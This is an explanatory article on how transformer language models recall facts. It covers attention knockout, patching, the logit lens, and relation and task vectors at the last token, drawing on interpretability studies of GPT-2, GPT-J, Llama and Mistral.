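# How language models read out a fact: relation propagation and attribute extraction by attention heads

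## How does a language model complete a factual sentence?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a score for every word that might come next. In factual recall, the right next word depends on a fact that the text does not state. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model that has learned where the Colosseum is gives its highest score to "Italy". The prompt does not contain that word, so it has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how this happens by trying to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Short factual sentences suit this work because the answer is usually one word, and a small change to the prompt, such as replacing "country" with "city", changes the answer predictably.

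Researchers describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as the Colosseum, the country it is in, and Italy. Many papers call the attribute the "object". The example sentence comes from *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), which put "Fact:" in front of such prompts because the prefix slightly improved the model's answers. The subject and the relation appear at different places in the sentence, and the model predicts the answer from the last word, "of", which by itself carries no information about either. A good part of factual recall therefore consists of moving information about the Colosseum and the relation to "of", so that the model can favour "Italy" there.

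### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Less common words take several tokens. "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for examining language models. Other models split the word differently. Papers often refer to the subject's last token because it is the first position at which the model has the whole name available. Answers can also span several tokens, so a model that predicts "Wash" may be starting "Washington".

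The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. That vector then goes through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Each layer adds something to the vector:

x_i^l = x_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + m_i^l

The subscript i is the position in the text, and the superscript l is the layer, not a power. The term a_i^l is the combined output of the layer's attention heads at that position, and m_i^l is the output of its MLP (feed-forward) layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector x the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Every component reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by addition. Each output stays in the sum unless a later component adds its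 negative.

An MLP layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix:

m_i^l = σ((x_i^(l−1) + a_i^l) W_in) W_out

Researchers often interpret the layer in this formula as a memory. Each column of W_in responds to some pattern in the vector, and when that pattern is present, the layer adds the matching row of W_out. If the vector already identifies the Colosseum, this pair could add a component that points towards "Rome" or "amphitheatre". GPT-J differs from the formula in that its MLP layers take only x_i^(l−1) as input and run in parallel with attention.

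Only attention heads move information between positions, and each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In the Colosseum prompt, the subject comes before the relation, so the vectors at "The Colosseum" are the same whether the sentence continues with "is in the country of" or "is in the city of". What the model computes about the Colosseum at those positions therefore cannot depend on which attribute the relation specifies.

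### One attention head at the last token

Each layer has many attention heads, which work side by side and add their outputs together. Let N be the last token and x_j the residual stream at position j as the head receives it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head in a form that gives, at the last token:

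head output at N = Σ_j A_Nj · x_j W_V W_O

The sum runs over all positions j up to and including N. A_Nj is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position j contributes. The value matrix W_V compresses the vector x_j into the head's much smaller space (64 dimensions in GPT-2 XL), and the output matrix W_O expands the result back to full size. Because of this bottleneck, a head can carry only a small part of the information at a position.

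The attention weights have their own formula:

A_Nj = softmax over j of (x_N W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d

The query matrix W_Q turns the last token's vector into a query, and the key matrix W_K turns each position's vector into a key. The dot product of the query and each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension d, gives a raw score for that position, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In an invented example, a head might put a weight of 0.7 on the last token of "Colosseum", 0.2 on "country" and 0.1 on the opening "The". Its output would then be 0.7 times the transformed vector for "Colosseum", plus 0.2 times the one for "country", plus 0.1 times the one for "The".

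A head's query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it writes when it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, and then run it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they study, ignoring normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

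In the formula's term for a given subject position, the last token's vector x_N appears only in the attention weight A_Nj. The subject's vectors are identical in the "country" and "city" versions of the Colosseum prompt, so a given head writes the same vector from that position in both, and only its strength can differ. If the model answers "Italy" to one and "Rome" to the other, the difference must come from heads that change how strongly they attend to the subject, from what heads bring over from the relation's words, or from MLP layers that act on the result.

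### From vectors to scores, and how researchers look inside

After the final layer L, the model multiplies the last token's vector by the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one column per vocabulary item. This gives one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. For example, the logit for "Italy" can be compared with the logit for "France" or with the average over the vocabulary.

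The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to compute which words the model would favour if it stopped there. Lincroft and colleagues give an example from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, in which "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 vector at "Tower". Their main caveat is that the method shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it. The results can also be distorted. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network. Subject-specific words among the top words from a middle layer are therefore good evidence that the information is present there, but their absence is only weak evidence that it is missing.

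Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to single components. The final vector is a sum of everything the heads and MLP layers have written at the last token, plus the original token vector. So the logit for "Italy" is a sum as well, and each component's share is the dot product of its output with the "Italy" column of the unembedding. A head's share divides further by source position:

share of position j = A_Nj · x_j W_V W_O W_U[Italy]

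Chughtai and colleagues rely on this finer split to tell apart what a head draws from the subject's tokens and what it draws from the relation's. (The calculation holds the final normalisation step fixed, a simplification that most of this literature makes.)

The measure covers only direct effects, so a head receives no share for writing something that a later MLP layer converts into "Italy". It can also mislead when one component writes a vector and a later one removes it. The two contributions largely cancel, so the first component's share, taken alone, misrepresents its effect on the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studies this problem in a small four-layer model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) add in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the method degrades with distance from the unembedding, so its results are least reliable for early layers.

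Patching changes the model's activations, the vectors it computes along the way, whereas both earlier techniques only observe the model. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and, at one chosen layer and position, overwrites the vector with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten vector carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

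The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the Colosseum as an example. Exchanging activations with a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while exchanging them between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which attribute the model recalls. The method's chief limitation is that it cannot detect a component that behaves the same way in both prompts, however much the answer depends on it. The direction of the exchange also matters, because an activation can be sufficient to restore the answer without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. Copying an activation from the intact run into a corrupted one tests sufficiency, and copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests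 necessity.

Many experiments on factual recall set a component's output to zero or block attention from one position to another, which is called attention knockout. Such removals tend to understate a component's importance, because other components make up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation came to about 70% of the missing effect. A large drop after a removal is therefore more informative than a small one. Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation for the compensation from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream neurons and similar units, 52 opposed the signal from the components that carried the true-or-false judgment, in proportion to its strength. On this view, the compensating units were already active in the intact model, and the removal took away the signal they were opposing.

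### The three-stage account

Most later work starts from the account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, taken from an existing collection of factual statements. Because they kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, their account covers successful recall and does not try to explain errors. They counted every token outside the subject as part of the relation, so in the Colosseum sentence the relation is the whole phrase "is in the country of".

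In Geva and colleagues' account, recall begins with subject enrichment. Across the early and middle layers, the model builds a vector at the subject's last token that encodes many of the subject's attributes. For the Colosseum, these might include Rome, Italy, gladiators and stone. In relation propagation, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, so that the vector at "of" comes to reflect that the next word should be a country. In attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers then carry the requested attribute from the enriched subject to the last token. Geva and colleagues describe the last token's vector at this point as a query to the subject's vector, and they observed extraction by attention in roughly 70% of the predictions.

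The stages are only partly sequential. Enrichment happens at the subject's position and relation propagation at the end of the prompt, so the same layers can carry out both. Extraction depends on both, because enrichment supplies most of the information the heads can extract, and the relation singles out "Italy" from everything else at the subject's position.

The last stage was the surprising one. A year earlier, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts. They hypothesised that these layers recall the memorised properties of a subject at its last token, where the properties accumulate, and that attention in the high layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt. This was consistent with the reading of MLP layers as memories and with earlier work in which attention heads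 mostly copied information between token positions. Under this hypothesis, the heads would not have to store any facts themselves.

Geva and colleagues agreed that MLP layers add information about the subject at its position, although they stressed the early layers more than the middle ones. They disagreed with the hypothesis about attention. In their analysis, attention heads promote one of the many available attributes, and the heads' W_V and W_O matrices often encode the link between a subject and its attribute. They introduce this result with "perhaps surprisingly" and contrast it with the common belief that MLP layers hold such information. In the head formula, the disagreement is about what W_V W_O does to the subject's vector. If the product passed on a direction that already meant "Italy", the head would be copying. If it turned a direction that means "Colosseum" into one that means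 "Italy", the head would store part of the fact. The formula permits either, so experiments have to settle which happens, and the answer may differ between heads.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe this outline as the "canonical picture", in which subject information gathers at the end of the subject's name, relation information moves to later positions through attention, and attention retrieves the answer. They also list refinements: the model recalls a fact by adding up several partial contributions, and researchers can isolate the relation information at the last token and transplant it into other prompts.

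Geva and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence for enrichment. They took the 50 words that the logit lens ranks highest at the subject's last token and measured what share of them, excluding common words, also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For the average of a subject's initial token vectors in GPT-2 XL, it was only about 4%, which suggests that the layers supply most of these words. To find out which components supply them, they set the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at that position to zero. Removing early MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. The measure is loose because it counts words associated with the subject, even if they don't describe it correctly. For Sukarno, Indonesia's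 first president, the top words at layer 40 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". MLP layers may also dominate only in some models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found early MLP layers decisive in GPT models and LLaMA 3.1-8B but early attention layers central in LLaMA 3.2-3B and most Qwen models.

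## When do the relation and the subject reach the last token?

Enrichment happens at the subject's position, so attention must carry the result to the last token. Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find the layers where the prediction depends on the last token attending to the subject, and the layers where it depends on the last token attending to the rest of the prompt.

### How attention knockout works

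To keep every position from reading later ones, GPT-type models use a mask M, whose entries they add to the raw attention scores just before the softmax. For a position that the head may read, the mask entry is 0 and changes nothing. For a later position it is minus infinity. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e to the power of minus infinity is 0, so that position gets no weight. Knockout applies the same device to earlier positions. To stop position r from reading position c in layer l+1, the researcher sets

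M_rc^(l+1, h) = −∞ for every head h

The index is l+1 because the heads of that layer read the vectors that layer l produced.

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple", and treat each word as one token. Geva and colleagues blocked three sets of connections, one set at a time:

| What the last token cannot read | Connections cut | What it can still read |
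|---|---|---|
| Subject | "by" to "Beats" and "Music" | "is", "owned", "by" |
| Non-subject positions | "by" to "is" and "owned" | "Beats", "Music", "by" |
| Itself | "by" to "by" | "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned" |

All connections among the other words stay in place, so "owned" can still read "Music".

The researcher first runs the model normally to get the probability of "Apple", then blocks one set of connections in a window of neighbouring layers, runs the model again and computes the relative change in that probability. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, is a drop of 60%. Repeating this while moving the window from the bottom of the network to the top produces a curve whose low points show the layers where the connections matter most. The window covered 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's layers.

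Blocking attention to one token also raises a head's weights on the others, because the weights must still add up to 1. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the subject, 0.2 on the relation and 0.1 on the first word. If the subject is blocked, the head puts about 0.67 on the relation and 0.33 on the first word, and later layers receive a vector unlike the ones they normally process. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) concede in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* that this disturbance could by itself explain a drop in probability. But the drops are confined to particular layers, which they take as evidence that specific information is missing.

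### Two peaks, with the relation first

In both models, blocking the subject had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, where the probability of the correct attribute fell by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject positions had the largest effect in earlier layers, where the probability fell by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues concluded that the relation reaches the last token before the subject does.

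They also tested which part of the subject matters by blocking the last token's attention to all but one of the subject's tokens. The model usually still made the same prediction if the last token could attend to the end of the subject's name. If it could attend only to an earlier part, the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50% to 100%. This fits the idea that enrichment builds up the useful vector at the subject's last token.

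Word order might have produced the result, since many prompts name the subject first. Geva and colleagues therefore split the prompts into those that begin with the subject, like "Beats Music is owned by", and those that don't, like "The headquarter of WWE is in". Subject information reached the last token in the same range of layers in both groups, but blocking the non-subject positions did more damage in the second group, and the damage was spread over all the layers.

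They attribute this difference to the first position in the prompt. In GPT-type models, the probability of the predicted answer falls considerably when the last token cannot attend to the first word, whatever that word is. They therefore repeated the experiment with the connections to the first word left intact. The largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the non-subject positions shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks remained, in the same order, but the original percentages overstate how much the prediction depends on information about the subject and the relation.

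The two peaks also appeared with windows of 5 to 21 layers. With a single-layer window in GPT-2 XL, blocking the non-subject positions made no clear difference, which may mean that the relation reaches the last token over several layers. Because the method needs wide windows, it can't show precisely at which layer information arrives. Endy and colleagues found that large windows produce smooth, diffuse curves, while small ones produce short spikes. In their smallest models, a 9-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers. They also plot each result at the first layer of the window, whereas Geva and colleagues plot it at the centre. For both reasons, a difference of a few layers between two papers means little.

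### Transfer, storage and indirect routes

Knockout tests where critical information travels, which is a different question from where the model keeps it. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing addresses the second question by adding noise to the subject's tokens and restoring one internal vector at a time, to see which vectors can bring the answer back. A large drop when the subject is out of reach in layer 30 does not show that layer 30 stores the fact. The subject's vector may have contained the answer since layer 15, or the heads in layer 30 may produce the answer as they read the subject. Nor does the drop reveal what the connection carried. (Geva and colleagues looked into this by checking how often attention outputs favour the correct attribute while connections are blocked.)

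The method's main weakness is leakage. Even if the last token cannot attend to "owned" in layers 10 to 18, it may already have received the word's information in layer 5. Information can also arrive indirectly through other words. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls the indirect paths between two tokens their "runway". The later token can adjust how much it takes directly from the earlier one, but it cannot separate out information that the words in between have already absorbed. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word "owned" comes after the subject and can take up information about it. Blocking "owned" may therefore also remove some information about Beats Music.

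Geva and colleagues acknowledge the leakage and give two replies. First, they block a range of layers to leave less opportunity for information to get around the block. Second, they aimed to find critical connections, which remain critical even if some information leaks past them. The second reply is sound for the peaks, since a large drop shows that the model needed the blocked connections despite any other routes. It does not help with the flat parts of a curve, where the information may have arrived earlier or by another route. Knockout is therefore better at showing that the last token reads the subject in the upper layers than at showing that it has no information about the subject before then.

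A large share of the information can reach the last token indirectly, through other tokens. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and blocked connections into the subject, the relation and the last token. Blocking connections from the year to the subject's tokens hurt recall when done in the early and middle layers, while blocking those to the last token hurt it from the middle layers onward. Blocking connections from the year to the relation words had little effect.

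Niwa and colleagues then let the year through one route at a time and measured how much each route raised the correct answer's logit relative to a competing answer's. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the two routes' combined effect for questions about which office a person held, and 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. An experiment that cut only the connections into the last token would miss much of the year's influence, especially for questions about offices.

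The year is an extra condition in these prompts, but any relation words that come before the subject can also pass information through the subject's position. In "The headquarter of WWE is in", the vector at "WWE" can already reflect that the question is about a headquarters. For such prompts, a late drop from blocking the subject could partly come from losing relation information.

### Recall, guesswork and ordinary text

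A model can also give a correct answer without recalling the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The prompts came from CounterFact, the collection of factual statements that Geva and colleagues also used. Saynova's team judged that 510 of them probably allowed such a shortcut and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact.

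They then built separate sets of prompts for four kinds of prediction. For exact recall, the model had to give the correct answer consistently across paraphrases, about a well-known subject and with no shortcut that their filters could detect. Guesses were answers of the right type that did not hold up across paraphrases. The shortcut set used invented names, about which the model cannot have memorised anything. The last set consisted of ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact. Knockout on GPT-2 XL, with the same 9-layer window, gave a different pattern for each:

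| Kind of prediction | Drop when the subject is blocked | Drop when early non-subject positions are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Shortcut | almost none | about 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Once guesses and shortcuts are excluded, the prediction depends more heavily on reading the subject, as one would expect if the model is recalling something about it. This strengthens the subject result. The early non-subject result is weaker, because the effect is largest for guesswork and ordinary text, and ordinary text has no factual relation to pass on. At least part of the early peak therefore probably reflects something more general, such as information from the surrounding words that helps the model predict what kind of word comes next.

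The 1,322 prompts in the exact-recall set cover only 191 facts and seven relations, and the subject always comes first. Saynova and colleagues also say that some shortcuts got past their filters.

### Does the order hold in other models?

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports an early confirmation, using prompts that contain a passage of text as well as a question. Blocking the question's relation in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the answer, and so did blocking the question's subject in the layers after those.

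Later replications agree more about the subject than about the relation. Endy and colleagues ran knockout on 672 CounterFact facts in three sizes of GPT-2 and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. In every model, the last token depended on the subject in the later-middle layers. GPT-2 also depended strongly on the relation in the very early layers. The consistent pattern that Endy and colleagues describe across the transformers includes the late subject flow, the importance of the first word and the small effect of blocking the last token from itself, but not an early relation peak. In Mamba, a family of models that uses a recurrent update instead of standard attention, the relation mattered only in the later layers.

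Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, likewise found that subject information reached the last token late in the multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM, but the relation and the subject did not arrive in a clean sequence. In XGLM, blocking the non-subject positions hurt predictions most in the early layers but still hurt them up to the last layers. In EuroLLM, the damage peaked once early and once late. The researchers concluded that knockout alone could not establish the path of the relation information. When they instead moved the last token's vector between prompts, they found that it contained the relation before the attribute.

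Part of the difficulty is that the non-subject tokens include more than the relation. In "The official religion in Thailand is", they include "The" and "in" as well as "religion". Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, marked the relation words by hand and blocked only those, using a 6-layer window in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. The relation and the subject then both mattered in layers 10 to 20, for English and non-English prompts alike. This may be because many of their prompts open with "The", which was not marked, so the first-position effect no longer counts towards the relation. However, unmarked words such as "official" or "in" may also carry some of the relation to the last token, which this narrower definition would miss.

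The clearest recent support for the order comes from patching. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the last token's vector from one prompt into another in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. If the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France and the vector comes from a prompt about the language of France, the answer "French" means the relation was transferred. If the vector comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan, "Tokyo" means the subject's influence was transferred. Agarwal dated each kind of transfer to the first layer at which it worked more than 40% of the time, provided it also did so at the next layer tested.

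| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%. In the early layers, copying the vector at the subject's own position instead changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases. So the subject information was available from the start but took effect late at the last token. Agarwal's prompts are simple, though, and most of the eight types involve past tenses, plurals, opposites and similar relations rather than facts about named things.

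Patching and knockout also measure the timing of different events. After a patch, the last token can still read the original subject and relation in all the remaining layers. The copied vector can determine the answer only if that later reading does not override it, so Agarwal's figures mark roughly when the last token has read enough to determine the answer, whereas knockout shows when it is reading. This helps to reconcile the two results for Llama-3.2-3B. At a 50% threshold, the relation takes effect at layer 14 instead of layer 6, only four layers before the subject, and both layers fall within the range where Lu and colleagues found that blocking either the relation or the subject does damage. In this model, the relation seems to take effect at the last token somewhat before the subject does, while attention is still bringing in information about both.

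## What does the last token carry about the relation before it reads the subject?

If the relation affects the vector at the last token in earlier layers than the subject does, then in some layers that vector should carry information about the kind of answer needed but not about the subject. In "Given Germany, the capital of this country is", the vector at "is" might represent the relation "capital of". It might instead represent only a type of answer, which would make every city name more likely, or features of the prompt's format, such as its language. The model can compute any of these without using the information that the country is Germany.

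### Restoring the last token's vectors

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for such layers with a version of causal tracing. They collected about 3,500 pairs of subjects and attributes from 22 relations and put them into a fixed template, which gives prompts like "Given banana, the color of this food is". As Meng and colleagues had done, they added noise to the subject, here "banana", and restored one vector at a time from an intact run. For each vector they computed

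subject effect = P(attribute | noisy subject, vector restored) − P(attribute | noisy subject)

The relation effect is the same difference, measured with the noise on the relation's tokens. Suppose that noise on either the subject or the relation lowers the probability of "yellow" from 0.8 to 0.1. Restoring the last token's vector at layer 10 might raise it to 0.5 when the relation was noisy but leave it at 0.1 when the subject was. That vector would then make up for noise on the relation but not on the subject.

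In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the last token's vectors showed neither effect in layers 0 to 3, only the relation effect in layers 4 to 15, and both effects in layers 16 to 31. Llama-2-7b-chat had the same three stages, except that the relation effect began at layer 9. The missing subject effect is weaker evidence than the relation effect because the last token keeps reading the noisy subject after the restored layer, which could cancel out a small amount of subject information in the restored vector.

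The pattern also depends on the prompt. When the relation came first, as in "Tell me that the color of banana is", the relation effect still appeared earlier, but the gap was smaller. For past tenses and comparatives, the order reversed. The subject had a clear effect from the first layer, while the relation effect rose gradually. Agarwal's patching experiments, however, found the relation first in a set of prompts that included past tenses and plurals. The difference may be due to the methods, since Wang and colleagues measured which vectors can repair a damaged prompt and Agarwal measured which ones can override an intact prompt.

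### Moving the vectors into another prompt

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the vectors from the relation-only layers work in a different sentence. They took the last token's vectors from a prompt about one subject and relation, (s1, r1), and put them into a prompt about another subject and relation, (s2, r2). For example, the vectors might come from "Given milk, the color of this food is" and go into "Given blueberry, the taste of this food is". The model's answer shows what the transplant determined:

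| Answer | Subject and relation | What the transplanted vectors determined |
|---|---|---|
| "sweet" | (s2, r2) | nothing |
| "blue" | (s2, r1) | the relation |
| "white" | (s1, r1) | the whole answer |

They replaced every vector at the last token from the first layer up to a chosen end layer. This has the same effect on the next-word prediction as replacing only the vector at the end layer. No other position can read the last token, so its earlier vectors affect the prediction only through its later ones.

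For countries and capitals in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the results were as follows, with the layers numbered from 1 to 32:

| Last layer transplanted | Answer to (s2, r1) | Answer to (s1, r1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |

Suppose the vectors come from a prompt about the capital of France and go into one about the currency of Germany. With the layer 12 vector, the model usually outputs "Berlin", which is the answer to neither prompt. It would output "Paris" if the vector already contained the finished answer. The vector must therefore contain something that makes the model output a capital, which later layers combine with the subject of the receiving prompt. With vectors from layer 18 onward, the model outputs "Paris" even though the last token can still attend to "Germany", so by then the vector contains enough about France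 to settle the answer. The experiment does not show whether it already contains "Paris" or still contains France and the relation in a form that later layers turn into "Paris".

The other nine relations followed the same pattern. With an end layer between 9 and 17, the model answered (s2, r1) in 82% to 91% of cases. With a later end layer, it answered (s1, r1) in 87% to 98%.

The relation effect began around layer 4, but transplants ending in layers 5 to 8 rarely worked. The relation may still be incomplete at that depth. The receiving prompt's own words may also override an early transplant, as in Agarwal's experiments, so the low success rate doesn't prove that the relation is absent. The test was otherwise fairly easy, because both prompts used the same template and some receiving prompts asked odd questions, such as the height of a banana, which probably interfered little with the transplant.

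Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, had already found a similar pattern in tasks where the answer appears in the prompt. In one task, the model reads a short story and answers a question about the city, the main character or the character's job. When they copied the last token's middle-layer vector from one prompt into a second, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. They tested 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the answer that combined the first question with the second text reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer. A request can therefore be moved separately from its subject in reading tasks as well as in recall of stored facts, and in models smaller and larger than 7 billion parameters.

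### Supplying the relation to a prompt without one

In a second test, Wang and colleagues removed the relation from the receiving prompt, leaving only "Given <subject>," or the subject followed by a hyphen. They then inserted a relation vector at the last token in the relation-only layers. For most relations, the model named the right attribute nearly as often as it did with the full prompt, and for a few, more often. The results varied little with the subject of the prompt that supplied the vector, as one would expect if the vector contains little information about that subject.

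The test worked poorly for a star's constellation and a company's CEO, which Wang and colleagues describe as complex relations. With the first template, the subject's own vectors can't be the problem, because they are the same in "Given Microsoft," as in the full prompt. The full prompt must supply something at the last token that the inserted vector does not. One possible source is attention heads in later layers that read the relation's words directly, since a subject-only prompt lacks those words.

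The vectors also worked in ordinary questions. When a user asked for the currency of Germany, inserting the vector for "capital of" could make the model answer "Berlin". For country capitals, this succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% when Wang and colleagues instead added a sentence to the question saying they wanted the capital.

### Relation effects at the end of the prompt

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) also added noise to the relation's tokens, but restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers instead of whole vectors. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last relation token raised the probability of the answer by 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with at most 0.06 points at any other position. In GPT-J, the increase was 3.15 points at that token and at most 0.06 elsewhere. In Llama-2-7B, the increase at that token was only 0.06 points, though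 still three times the next largest.

In these prompts, the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, like "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". Everything that affects the answer has to end up there, so part of the concentration follows from the architecture. The result fits with the relation gathering at the last token, but it gives little information about the form in which that token holds it.

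Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to study the form in which the last token carries the relation. For each relation, they collected 200 possible attributes from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked words at the last token were on that list. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. They conclude that the last token builds up a set of attributes suited to the relation, from which the model extracts the right one. But every prompt contained a subject, and information about it starts reaching the last token well before layer 36, so the later part of the rise could reflect that information.

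Wang and colleagues give an example of such a set from Mistral-7B-Instruct. For a prompt about which sport Roberto Clemente played, the top words at layer 16 included "football", "basketball", "tennis" and "cricket", and "baseball" came first at layer 27. For the colour of a banana, "yellow" was already the top word at layer 16, so the boundary between the stages may fall at different layers for different facts.

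### The same kind of vector from examples

A prompt can also convey a relation through examples, without naming it. Given "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", the model has to infer that it should give a capital. This is called in-context learning, and a prompt with several examples is called a few-shot prompt. Two groups independently found in 2023 that the last token of such a prompt carries a vector that can transfer the task to a prompt without examples.

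Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To get a vector that reflected the examples but not the item the model had to complete, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated item, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and put the saved vector at the arrow. Across 18 tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of normal few-shot prompting. Without the vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%. For countries and capitals in LLaMA 13B, the words the logit lens ranked highest included possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Madrid", and words that describe the relation, such as "capital", "cities" and "administrative".

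Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to individual attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated a consistent task. Then they replaced one head's output at the last token with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

effect of head h = P(correct | shuffled prompt, h replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

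In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect over many tasks. These heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector v_t for a task t is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

v_t = Σ_h (average output of h on prompts for t)

A researcher adds a function vector to the last token's vector, whereas a task vector replaces that vector entirely. Adding function vectors at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors had little effect when added in late layers, where they should still work if they only raised the scores of certain words. Todd and colleagues therefore conclude that a function vector triggers further computation in the layers that follow.

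The two kinds of vector are probably closely related. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that both methods extract similar representations, and that both work mainly at the colon just before an answer. Researchers agree less about what the vectors contain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and works like a single representative example, which would make it less abstract than a relation.

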